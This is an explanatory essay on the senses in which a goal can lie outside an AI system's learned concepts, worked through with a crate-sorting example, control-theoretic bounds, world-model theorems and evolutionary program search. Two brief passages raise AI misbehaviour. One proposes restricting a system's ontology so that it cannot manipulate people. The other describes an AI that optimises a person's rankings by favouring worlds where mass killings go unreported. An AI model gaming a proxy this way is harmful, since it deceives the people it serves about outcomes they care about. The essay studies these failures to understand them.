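# Senses in which a goal can lie outside an AI system's learned ontology

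## What does it mean for a goal to lie outside a system's concepts?

During training, an AI system learns to reduce raw input, such as pixels, text or sensor readings, to a smaller set of distinctions, which it uses to predict and choose. Researchers call this internal description of the world the system's ontology, a term borrowed from philosophy. The person who sets a goal may care about distinctions in the world that the system never learned to draw. For example, a program that sorts letters by postcode probably has nothing inside it that corresponds to whether a letter brings bad news, so the goal of holding back bad news would lie outside its ontology. How badly a system would do at such a goal, and whether more computing power would help, depends on how the goal fails to fit its ontology.

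The question grew out of attempts to write goals for artificial agents whose picture of the world changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) pointed out that a goal stated in the terms of one world model may stop being well defined once the agent adopts a better model. The article *ontology identification* gives the test case of an imaginary machine that is meant to make as much diamond as possible and then learns new physics. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on, describes the same difficulty. In all this work, somebody writes the goal first and the ontology changes afterwards. It is easier to see the different kinds of misfit if we keep the ontology fixed and vary the goal.

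### Ontologies and features

A *learned ontology* is the set of distinctions and features a trained system uses to describe the world, together with the ways it can combine them. So two systems that both register redness and straps have different ontologies if only one can form "red and strapped".

A *feature* is a property of the input or the world that a system's internal activity tracks, such as "this crate is red". Tracking requires a causal role as well as correlation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for examining networks from within, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that the activity predict the presence of a concept and that strengthening or suppressing the activity change the behaviour tied to that concept. They use "feature" for the structure inside the network, while other researchers use it for the property outside. In *Mechanistic Interpretability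 Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend using the philosophers' terms to keep the two apart, with "vehicle" for the internal carrier and "content" for what it represents. From here on, "feature" means the content, so a network can have the feature redness even if its vehicle is spread over ten thousand neurons.

People may have no words for some of these contents, as Barez and colleagues point out, so a list of a system's features in English will probably leave some out. Accurate prediction also doesn't determine which features a system has. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two idealised learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Each learner's variable has to account for everything that the observations have in common. Alice can be certain that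 her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if each observation alone is enough to determine hers. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition because it can be determined from any region of the gas, and nothing else links the regions. Any learner who explains what the regions share therefore has temperature in some form. Most quantities that a goal might involve don't meet the condition, so two systems that make the same predictions can differ in which goals they can express.

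Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct list of features. If they are right, "in the ontology" is less precise than the definition suggests, though we can stipulate the list in a worked example.

### Internal and revealed goals

A *goal* is a ranking of outcomes in which, for any two outcomes, either one is better or they tie. The *referent* of a goal is the thing or property in the world that the goal is about. For example, the referent of the goal of making paperclips is paperclips. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that a paperclip-maximizing agent's world model must include paperclips, because the agent's goals are specified in terms of that model.

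That holds for an *internal goal*, one the system itself represents and uses to choose its actions, but not for a *revealed goal*, which an observer ascribes to a system because of what it reliably brings about. The distinction comes from a 2026 essay, *beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, which uses a growing ice crystal as its example of a purely revealed goal. The crystal keeps extending its own form, and an observer may find it useful to call this its goal, although the crystal represents nothing. The essay's other example is a worm with 302 neurons, which can plausibly have the internal goal of avoiding extreme heat and cold but cannot want a job, because its model of the world has no jobs in it. A companion essay, *an informal definition of goals for embedded agents*, proposes identifying internal goals as the events that an agent's model of itself treats as likely, but only if the agent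 acts to make them happen.

Observers describe revealed goals in their own vocabulary, and more than one description may fit. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing for this" predicts its behaviour well. A mouse that turns towards the cheese at every fork scores high. But the same behaviour may fit both a broad goal, such as winning a tennis match, and a more specific one, such as winning it by some margin, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure. The ambiguity matters even if one doesn't accept that conclusion. A machine that scraps every heavy crate is pursuing "scrap the heavy ones" perfectly and "scrap the very heavy ones" imperfectly, and an observer can't tell from its behaviour alone which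 description its builder had in mind.

If a goal lies outside a system's ontology, then almost by definition the system cannot hold that exact goal internally. The open question is how well the system can still serve the goal when someone trains, instructs or selects it to do so.

### A machine, some crates and three goals

Suppose a machine at the end of a conveyor belt must ship or scrap each crate that arrives. A crate is red or blue, has a strap or lacks one, falls into a weight grade from 1 to 6, and is either contaminated or clean. These properties are independent, and the values of each are equally common. The machine tracks colour, strap, and whether the crate is light (grades 1 to 3) or heavy (grades 4 to 6). There are 48 kinds of crate, which the machine can sort into only eight groups.

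Goal A is to scrap the contaminated crates and ship the rest. The chance that a crate is contaminated is one half whatever the machine registers about it, so every sorting rule gets 50% of crates right on average. This is an *absent referent*, meaning that nothing in the system tracks what the goal is about.

Goal B is to scrap grades 5 and 6. A machine that ships everything is right about 67% of the time, because four of the six grades should be shipped. Scrapping all the heavy crates raises this to 83%, with grade 4 as the only mistake. The machine would need the full grades to reach 100%. It has a notion of weight, but it separates light from heavy at the wrong point for this goal. This is a case of *wrong grain*, which covers any system whose categories are coarser or finer than the goal's, or cut across them.

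Goal C is to scrap crates that are red or strapped but not both. Neither feature is useful alone, since half of the red crates should be scrapped and so should half of the blue ones. The machine needs a suitable *read-out*, the rule by which it computes a quantity from its features. The simplest kind compares a weighted sum with a threshold, and it fails here. Suppose *r* is 1 for red crates and 0 for blue ones, *s* is 1 for strapped crates and 0 for unstrapped ones, and the machine scraps a crate whenever *ar* + *bs* exceeds a threshold *t*. An unstrapped blue crate must ship, so *t* is at least 0. Crates that are only red or only strapped must be scrapped, so *a* and *b* both exceed *t*. But then *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, and the machine wrongly scraps crates that are both. No rule of this type gets more than 75% right. If the machine can also compute the product *rs*, it can use *r*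 + *s* − 2*rs*, which is 1 for exactly the crates that should be scrapped, and get 100% right.

Goal C is a small example of *long composition*, where the system can express the goal exactly, but only by combining many features in many steps. The natural measure for such goals is *description length*, the number of bits needed to state something in a given language or set of features. Goal C has a short description in the machine's features, but other goals might need millions of terms.

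The three goals differ in how much the machine's features reduce its uncertainty about the correct action for a crate. Wentworth and Lorell count one variable as a function of another when knowing the second leaves no uncertainty about the first. They measure the remaining uncertainty as conditional entropy, in bits. Under Goal A, the machine starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and its features remove none of it. Under Goal B, it starts with 0.92 bits, because shipping is the more likely answer, and the light-or-heavy feature cuts this to 0.46. Under Goal C, the features cut the uncertainty from 1 bit to zero, and the machine only has to compute the answer.

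The three senses are a way of organising cases, and the same example shows that the borders between them are not sharp. If contaminated crates were a little heavier than clean ones, the weight feature would slightly reduce the uncertainty under Goal A, and the problem could be called a very bad grain as easily as an absent referent. Goal B could also be called an absent referent, because nothing in the machine distinguishes grade 4 from grade 5. If a system's categories are finer than the goal's, it only has to combine some of them, which is already a small composition. A single goal can also have all three problems, as in "scrap contaminated crates of grade 5 or 6 that are red or strapped but not both".

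### Counting success in bits

Percentages of correct crates do not carry over to other tasks, so it helps to have a common unit. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one that needs only a ranking of outcomes and some way of weighing how large a set of outcomes is. Take the outcome that the system achieved, find the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, and convert that share to bits:

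bits of optimization = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits of optimisation, because two of the eight are at least that good.

A run of ten crates has 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong decisions. If we weight the patterns equally and rank them by the number of correct decisions, a perfect run scores 10 bits, because only one pattern has all ten right. Eight or more right covers 56 patterns, so eight right scores 4.2 bits. Seven right scores 2.5 bits and five right scores 0.7. The last two crates add more bits than the first eight together. Under Goal B, a machine that scraps everything heavy gets a little over eight crates in ten right on average, but a run with eight right scores less than half of the available bits.

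The measure has known weaknesses. It scores a single outcome, so a lucky run can score well. A machine that flips a coin for every crate averages about 1.1 bits per run. The score also depends on what counts as normal. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests weighing outcomes by how likely they would be under some default action. If the default is "ship everything" and the goal is Goal B, seven or more crates are handled correctly in 56% of runs, so the score for getting seven right falls from 2.5 bits to 0.8.

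Readers replying to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also objected that the measure ignores effort. If one button brings about the best possible world and the button beside it produces a taco, pressing the first earns vastly more bits, though both are equally easy to press. This matters little here, because bits measure how high an outcome ranks, and the effort needed to reach it has to be accounted for separately anyway.

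### Limits and costs

A system's shortfall on a goal can have two parts. The *limit* is the part that no extra computation would remove while the system's information and actions stay the same. The *resource gap* is the part that more computation, memory, data or search would remove. "Data" here means further examples to learn from, which help the system find a better rule for the features it has. A new sensor doesn't count as data because it would change the system's information.

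Three scores make the distinction between cost and limit exact: the system's current score, its ceiling, and the score it would reach with complete knowledge of the situation. The ceiling is the best average score that any rule could reach with the same information and actions, however long the rule took to find or run. Cost is the gap between the current score and the ceiling, and limit is the gap between the ceiling and the score with complete knowledge.

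As a starting point, the crate machine could ship everything. This would be a *blind policy*, a plan fixed in advance that uses no information about the present state (called open-loop control in control theory).

| Goal | Sense | Shipping everything | Ceiling | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: scrap the contaminated | absent referent | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50 points |
| B: scrap grades 5 and 6 | wrong grain | 67% | 83% | 17 points | 17 points |
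| C: scrap red or strapped, not both | long composition | 50% | 100% | 50 points | 0 points |

Whether a system faces a limit depends on what information and actions it is assumed to have, so a claim that it does is incomplete unless it specifies both. Suppose the scale under the belt registers all six grades, but training threw the detail away because no earlier task needed it. The last 17 points of Goal B are then a limit relative to the machine's three features, but not relative to the signal that enters the machine, since more training could recover the grades. Actions matter in the same way. If the machine is given an arm that can open crates, contamination may no longer be out of reach.

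The difference matters for predicting what a system could be made to do. The machine scores 50% on both Goal A and Goal C, but retraining on the same features may soon fix the failure at C, while no amount of it will fix the failure at A. If an engineer wants the machine to succeed, it makes sense to add a sensor for A and improve the training run for C. If the engineer is relying on the machine to fail, only the failure at A is dependable.

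Some people propose relying on such failures. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the idea of giving an AI an ontology that includes only fundamental physics, so that it would have more difficulty modelling human psychology and using that knowledge to manipulate people. But people consist of physical parts. If the system's physical information about a person is detailed enough, facts about that person's psychology follow from it by some enormously long composition. The restriction then only increases the computation needed to work out those facts, so how much it protects people depends on how much computation the system can get. If a system receives no signal that varies with a person's state of mind, however, more computation would not help it find out what that person is thinking.

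## What can a system achieve when it does not represent what the goal is about?

The crate machine gets only half its crates right when the goal is to scrap the contaminated ones, because nothing in it tracks contamination. There are several possible reasons for this. The signals reaching the machine may not vary with contamination. They may vary with it, but training may have led the machine to discard this information. Or the machine may keep all the information and still have no single feature for contamination. Its accuracy would be 50% in each case, but more computation or training would help in only some of these cases.

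### Where the information stops

Suppose contamination has no smell, colour or weight, and contaminated crates turn up at random. Everything the machine registers is then statistically independent of contamination, and so is anything it could work out from what it registers. The usual measure of such dependence is *mutual information*, written I(X;Y), the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. By the data processing inequality, I(X;F(Y)) is at most I(X;Y) for any function F. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) applies this to controllers. A controller computes its actions from its measurements, so the actions can't carry more information about the state of the world than the measurements do. If the measurements carry none, no better way of computing actions from them can make up the shortfall.

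Now suppose that a lamp upstream flashes whenever a contaminated crate passes it, ten seconds before the crate reaches the machine, and that the machine's camera records the flash. If the machine computes its features from the current image alone, they won't include the flash when it has to decide. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes both encoders that compress only the latest observation, as this one does, and encoders that fold each new observation into a running summary. An agent working from a summary can do as well as one working from the full history, provided the summary keeps the information that matters for the task. But a summary learned for one set of tasks may drop information needed for a later goal. A machine that drops the flash will stay at 50% with its current features, but retraining could improve it because its camera recorded the flash,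 as with the machine whose scale registered all six weight grades.

Lastly, suppose that contamination affects exactly those crates whose serial numbers have an odd digit sum, and that the machine tracks every digit because it needs them for routing. It has no feature for "contaminated", but a read-out that adds up the digits and checks whether the sum is odd would classify every crate correctly. The whole shortfall therefore comes from the computation needed to combine the digits, which makes this goal a long composition of features the machine already has.

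### What a bit of information buys

Most sensors are neither perfect nor useless. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a controller can gain from partial information. They measured success by the drop in the entropy of whatever the controller acts on, meaning the uncertainty about the state it ends up in. Their bound is:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open(max) + I(X;C)

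X is the state before the controller acts, X′ is the state afterwards, and C is the controller's setting, which determines its action. ΔH_closed is H(X) − H(X′), the entropy reduction that the controller achieves when its setting may depend on X. ΔH_open(max) is the largest reduction that any blind policy, whose setting does not depend on X, could achieve with the same actions, starting from whichever distribution of states is most favourable. I(X;C) is the number of bits of information that the setting carries about the state. Each of these bits therefore allows at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond the blind maximum.

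Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a short proof. After the controller takes a reading and arrives at a setting *c*, the possible states have some distribution p(x|*c*). The controller then applies one fixed action to that distribution, as a blind policy would, so the action can remove at most ΔH_open(max) from the remaining entropy H(X|*c*). The maximum has to range over all starting distributions because a reading can leave almost any of them. Averaging over settings gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open(max). Knowing the setting cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C), and H(X′) obeys the same lower bound. Since H(X) − H(X|C) is I(X;C), subtracting from H(X) gives the theorem, H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open(max) + I(X;C).

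The simplest example is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which a controller must turn into 0. The controller can either flip the bit or leave it alone. Neither action reduces entropy from any starting distribution, because flipping only swaps the two states. ΔH_open(max) is therefore zero. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the bit whenever it reads 1 and removes the full bit of entropy. A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it supplies 0.53 bits of information. Following the same rule with this sensor, the controller ends with a 0 in 90% of cases. The entropy of that outcome is also 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, the most that the bound allows.

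The controller needs no sensor if it has an action that forces the bit to 0 whatever its previous value. Similarly, a crate machine with a steriliser could sterilise every crate, ensuring that none ships contaminated, without representing contamination. Failing to represent the referent only matters to the extent that the right action depends on the referent's state. Under Goal A, the right action does depend on that state, so no single action is right for every crate.

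In some systems, at the opposite extreme, every blind action makes matters worse. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic process, the logistic map, in which each value *x* is followed by *rx*(1 − *x*). With *r* at 3.7825, a small uncertainty about the value grows by a factor of about 1.5 at each step. A controller that can only make small changes to *r* needs about 0.59 bits of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. Controllers with a coarse sensor came close to this minimum in simulations of about 10,000 trajectories.

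### From entropy to usefulness

Low entropy does not guarantee success. A sensor that is always wrong carries a full bit of information about the single bit above, because its reading determines the true value. A controller that treats the readings as correct then sets the bit to 1 every time. The outcome has no entropy, so the controller is perfect by this measure even though it always fails at the task. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite to control and add that control requires more.

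Using the theorem in reverse raises a related difficulty. *Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the derivation, presents it as a selection theorem, a result that infers something about a system's make-up from its success. If a controller reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could, it must have information about the state. But suppose the controller that can flip the bit or leave it has a third action, which forces the bit to 1. This action is useless for producing 0s, but it lets a blind policy remove a full bit of entropy. ΔH_open(max) rises from zero to one, and the theorem no longer implies that a controller which reliably produces 0s has any information about the state. Such a controller must still have some, because each of the three actions, taken blindly, produces a 0 at most half the time.

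Bania avoids this problem by replacing entropy with a cost for the controller to minimise. The controller can improve on the best blind policy by at most ρ(I), where I is the mutual information between its actions and the states, and ρ is a nondecreasing function with ρ(0) = 0. If the actions carry no information about the states that the cost depends on, the controller can't beat the best blind policy. This is the more useful result for an absent referent because it concerns how well the system achieves the goal itself.

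How much a little information helps depends on the task, and Bania notes that ρ may be very irregular. In one of Bania's examples, a controller has to push an object to position zero from a random starting point, using a noisy measurement of that point. If the noise has the same variance as the starting position, the measurement supplies half a bit. The best policy is then to push the object back by half of the measured distance, which halves the mean squared error compared with doing nothing, the best policy without a measurement.

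These results are hard to extend to long tasks. Adding up the information that the controller's action carries at each step gives a multi-step bound that Bania calls "very weak". The bound ignores correlations between earlier measurements and the current action, and some strategies violate it. According to *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008), the information at each step reduces entropy only by the amount that is new given all the previous steps, so ten readings of the same dial reduce entropy less than ten independent readings.

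Actions can also generate information. In another of Bania's examples, a controller must move a number from 1 to 0 without knowing at first whether its control adds to the number or subtracts from it. If the two directions are equally likely, no blind policy has an expected squared error below 1. But a controller that makes any move and observes the result learns the direction, and its second move brings the number to exactly 0. So a system that starts with no information about something may still be able to learn about it if its actions affect its inputs. Feedback from outside the system can also provide the missing information.

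### When the referent exists only in someone's model

Whether a crate is contaminated is a definite fact, even if nothing detects it. People's goals are often about things whose status is less definite. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values are a function of latent variables, the hidden quantities that a model infers from its data. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are latent variables because the eye receives only light. People care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, and may never find out.

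A person's goal can be about a latent variable in their own world model. An AI meant to serve that goal has its own world model, with different latent variables, so it has to find out what, if anything, in the world or in its model corresponds to the person's variable. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, which includes the question of what "corresponds" means.

Some variables do seem to have a counterpart. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of trees. The pattern recurs all over the Earth, and you can learn something about other trees by examining one, so even an AI with a radically different model could recognise it. The earlier analysis applies to such variables. If the AI's data contain the pattern, failing to represent it only makes the goal harder to achieve. If they don't, there is a limit to what the AI can achieve.

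A person may also value the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, neither a better sensor nor more computation will help. Even complete knowledge of such a world wouldn't provide a score for the ghosts' happiness, so this isn't quite a limit either. Somebody has to decide what the goal should mean in a world without ghosts before anyone can measure how far a system falls short of it.

Wentworth argues that an AI that adopts the person's model will inherit its errors and predict badly, but that if the AI keeps its own model, the variable may be undefined. These may not be the only options.

 

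An accurate model of the world could contain a model of the person, including their concept of ghosts. But this would give the AI the person's estimate of how happy the ghosts are, and optimising for an estimate can go badly wrong even when the thing being estimated is real. In the essay's main example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person gives low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news but doesn't notice killings that go unreported. The AI ends up favouring worlds where mass killings stay out of the news. The person could instead rank the AI's actions directly, but those actions may not fit the person's model of the world. A premodern thinker, for instance, might have had no way to make sense of genetic engineering.

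### What success at many goals implies

If a system can't do well without information, doing well should be evidence that it has some. The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often taken to show that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that it shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, which is true even of a blind policy that takes the same action in every state. They prove a stronger result, but only for agents that are good at many goals.

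Their agent lives in a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. It sees the current state in full. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability P. The simplest goals are to be in one of certain states now, at the next step or eventually. These can form sequences, and several sequences can form an either-or goal, which the agent meets by completing any one of them. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the choices of such an agent, one can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability with an error of at most:

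|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0) that handles goals up to depth 51, the error is at most 0.10. At depth 5,001, it is at most 0.01, or about 0.03 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9). The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability, so a perfect agent at that depth could treat the event as impossible.

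The proof uses either-or goals to infer what the agent has learned from its choices. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with probability P. The agent's goal is either to press a red button and then see the gate open at most *k* times in 25 pulls, or to press a blue button and then see it open more than *k* times. The agent can't influence the count after pressing a button, so its choice of button shows which result its policy treats as more likely. If P is 0.3, the chance of at most six openings is 34% and the chance of at most seven is 51%, so a perfect agent presses blue for every *k* up to 6 and red from 7 onwards. Dividing 7 by 25 gives an estimate for P of 0.28. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which is why the error bound grows with δ. The goal has depth 51 because each pull takes two sub-goals, one for returning to the lever and one for the result, and the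 button takes one more.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents could handle deeper goals.

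The result does not hold for myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next step. An agent that wants the gate open at the next step only needs to know that pulling the lever is its best option, and it will pull whether P is 0.2 or 0.9. Richens and colleagues proved that an optimal myopic agent's policy gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. The crate machine makes one decision per crate, so it could sort perfectly without any model of how its world changes. It would still need information about the crate in front of it, which the theorem assumes is available because the agent sees the whole state.

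For agents with longer horizons, the argument also shows how much an agent's success rate can fall when it doesn't know the gate's probability of opening. Suppose an agent has 30 pulls, with *k* set to 15, and presses the same button whether the gate opens 25% or 75% of the time. That button is wrong in one of the two cases, and there the agent will succeed less than 0.3% of the time. An agent with the right probability would succeed more than 99% of the time in either case.

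### When the agent can't see the state

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when part of the state is hidden, as it is for any system with an absent referent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to this case and to agents that choose at random. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons always gets at least half of the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing. Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough for deterministic agents, where each goal offers a choice between just two sequences.

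The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains why this is consistent with what was said above about missing information. The goals refer to the true states, and after pressing the button the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, since it will eventually reach the lever. It may then achieve the goal without registering that it has done so. Only the first decision requires knowledge, and for that the agent needs the probability but not the current state. Similarly, a crate machine could have the information that half of all crates are contaminated built into its policy and still be unable to tell which ones.

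The result also depends on how one sets up the goals. If the goals refer to observations instead of true states, an agent in a world where everything looks the same can be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

Other work concerns what an agent must remember about its own situation. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) treats prediction as a series of bets between two outcomes. An agent with low average regret, meaning that its average performance is close to the best achievable, can't often choose the worse bet when the other is much better. Its memory therefore has to separate histories that call for different bets. If the flash of the lamp upstream is the only sign of contamination, an agent that bets well on contamination must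 retain some trace of the flash. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that must work out from their own experience what kind of world they are in. Whatever they learn about it has to be in their memory.

### Which goals, and which states

Richens and colleagues assume competence at a whole family of goals, and success at a single goal implies much less about an agent's world model. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) examines how much information about the environment an optimal policy for a single goal must contain. For policies that assign one action to each state, counting the possible policies gives an upper limit. With 20 states and five actions, there are 5²⁰ such policies, so learning which one an agent follows yields at most about 46 bits. A full description of the environment's dynamics would need the probabilities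 of 20 possible next states for each of 100 state-action pairs. An agent's policy can therefore be optimal for one goal and leave most of those dynamics undetermined.

Even if the policy contains a model, the agent also may not plan with it. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy contains the information.

The set of states matters just as much, and the person applying the theorem chooses it. If the states are the eight groups that the crate machine can tell apart, competence at many goals about those groups implies an accurate model of how crates move between them, but implies nothing about contamination, which isn't part of any state. If contamination affected those movements, for example by rotting the straps, the eight groups might not satisfy the theorem's assumption that the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. To use the theorem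 as evidence that a system has learned about contamination, one would have to include contamination in the states and test the system on goals that depend on it.

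## Can feedback or a pointer stand in for a missing concept?

Nothing in the crate machine tracks contamination, but a laboratory could test for it. Someone could try many versions of the machine and keep the ones that perform best according to the laboratory's results. Alternatively, the machine's goal could refer to the laboratory, as in "scrap whatever the laboratory rejects". The machine would then need a feature for the laboratory's verdict but none for contamination.

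### Search by trial and selection

Natural selection can produce things that serve a goal even though nothing involved represents the goal. In the nineteenth century, soot from English factory towns blackened nearby tree trunks and made pale peppered moths easier for birds to spot. A few moths had a mutation that made them dark, and more of these survived to breed and pass on their dark wings. Within about fifty years, almost all the moths around Manchester were dark. An observer could call matching the bark a revealed goal, although the moths didn't choose their colour and their genes contain no representation of soot. The birds acted as the evaluator, because a moth's chance of survival depended on how hard it was for them to see, but they weren't trying to improve the moths' camouflage. So an evaluator doesn't need to understand the goal either, as long as its effects depend on what the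 goal refers to.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for computer programs in a similar way, but with large language models in place of random mutation. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The system prompts a language model with an earlier program from its database, a few others as inspiration, and their scores. The model proposes a change to the earlier program, and the system applies it, runs the evaluator on the result and stores the new program with its scores. The system repeats this cycle, favouring programs that scored well.

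The evaluator can be very simple. If the user wants the largest possible graph with some property, the evaluator runs the program to build a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. It contains no information about how to build a good one.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. The evaluator scored each program by the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often it reached that number from different random starting points.

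This is weaker evidence than the moths that a search can work without concepts, because the language models had already learned a great deal about matrices and programming, and users can describe the problem in the prompt. Such descriptions can matter a lot. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for small sets of points with a certain geometric property. AlphaEvolve did much better once the prompt stated how small a set was possible.

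### How many trials a search needs

The number of trials needed depends on how rare success is and how much each score reveals. Suppose the crate machine gets a washing unit with 20 on-off switches, and only one of the 2²⁰ settings removes contamination. After each wash, the laboratory reports only whether the crate is clean. If the machine tries settings at random, it will need about a million tries on average. By the measure used earlier, the right setting is worth 20 bits of optimisation. Random sampling takes about 2ᵏ tries to match an outcome worth *k* bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of tries.

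The search takes so long because nearly every test has the same result. On average, a test provides only about 0.00002 bits of information about the right setting.

Partial scores can provide much more. Suppose the contamination consists of four substances, each of which responds to its own group of five switches, and the laboratory reports which substances remain. The machine can search one group at a time and keep each setting that works. Each group takes 32 tries on average, so the whole search takes 128 on average. In general, splitting *k* bits into *m* equal stages reduces the average from 2ᵏ tries to *m* × 2^(*k*/*m*). If the laboratory reported how many switches were right, the machine could flip them one at a time, undo any flip that lowered the count, and finish within 21 tests.

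This works only if the score shows progress on one stage before the others are complete. Natural selection has the same requirement. A simple light-sensitive patch can be a step towards an eye only if it is already useful, or at least not much of a burden, to the animals that have it.

*Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (Gideoni and Gal, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of probabilities. Ideally, a search would produce only the best solutions, but a target that gives every other candidate zero probability can't show whether the search is getting closer. The paper replaces it with a target in which a candidate's probability is proportional to *R*^β, where *R* is the candidate's score and the user chooses β. A candidate with twice the score of another is twice as likely when β is 1 and 1,024 times as likely when β is 10. A low β wastes tries on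 poor candidates, while a very high one brings back the original problem.

Georgiev and colleagues found graded scores helpful when they used AlphaEvolve to look for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. They could have counted the cylinders that touched, but a score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful because it also reflected near misses.

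Better guesses reduce the number of trials too. If a language model is 1,024 times as likely as blind sampling to propose a good enough candidate, it saves 10 bits. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language models, whereas its predecessor FunSearch used millions. That saves roughly 10 bits, though AlphaEvolve differs in other ways, such as giving the model more feedback.

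Each trial also takes computing time. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on evaluating a single candidate. At that rate, a million blind tries would take about 12,000 years of computing, and 128 tries about a year and a half. Somebody also has to write the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would guide it to valid solutions. They had the relevant concepts but still found it hard to turn them into a score.

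The choice of evaluator also determines which candidates a search can include. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026), teams of AI agents looked for quantum programs that need fewer resources. One task was to compute the arcsine function, scored by the number of quantum bits multiplied by the number of times the program uses a certain resource-intensive operation. The agents began with programs that an ordinary computer can simulate, so each check took seconds, and lowered the score to 415,000. They then switched to Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs, which let them also use programs that are hard to verify by simulation. This lowered the score by another 11% to 370,000, at least 290 times lower than that of the best published method.

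### When the right action changes from case to case

Once the machine has found the right switch setting, it no longer needs the laboratory. Similarly, the 48-multiplication method works for every pair of matrices of that size. Each search needed information about a fixed fact, and its result preserves that information.

Sorting crates under Goal A is different because each new crate needs its own decision. The machine's eight groups of crates allow 256 sorting rules, and each rule gets 50% of new crates right on average, so selecting among them can't help. It may seem to help because if someone tries all 256 rules on the same 20 crates, the best rule will get about 15 right on average by luck. That rule will still average 50% on new crates.

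Real searches also produce programs that do well only on the cases used to select them. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems like AlphaEvolve. For programming contest problems, they took the programs that scored best on the public tests and rescored them on private ones. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a system improved its public score while losing 1,610 rating points on the private tests.

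Feedback can therefore make a good rule easier to find, but it can't make the rule more accurate than its inputs allow. For Goal A, the machine has to receive the laboratory's verdict on each crate before it acts.

### Goals fixed by deference

In a 1975 essay, *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that people often refer to things they can't identify. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of each was the same, roughly a large deciduous tree. But by "elm" he still meant elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. Since his ideas of the two trees were the same, something outside his head had to determine which one the word referred to. Part of Putnam's answer was that some members of a community can tell elms from beeches, and the others rely on them. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

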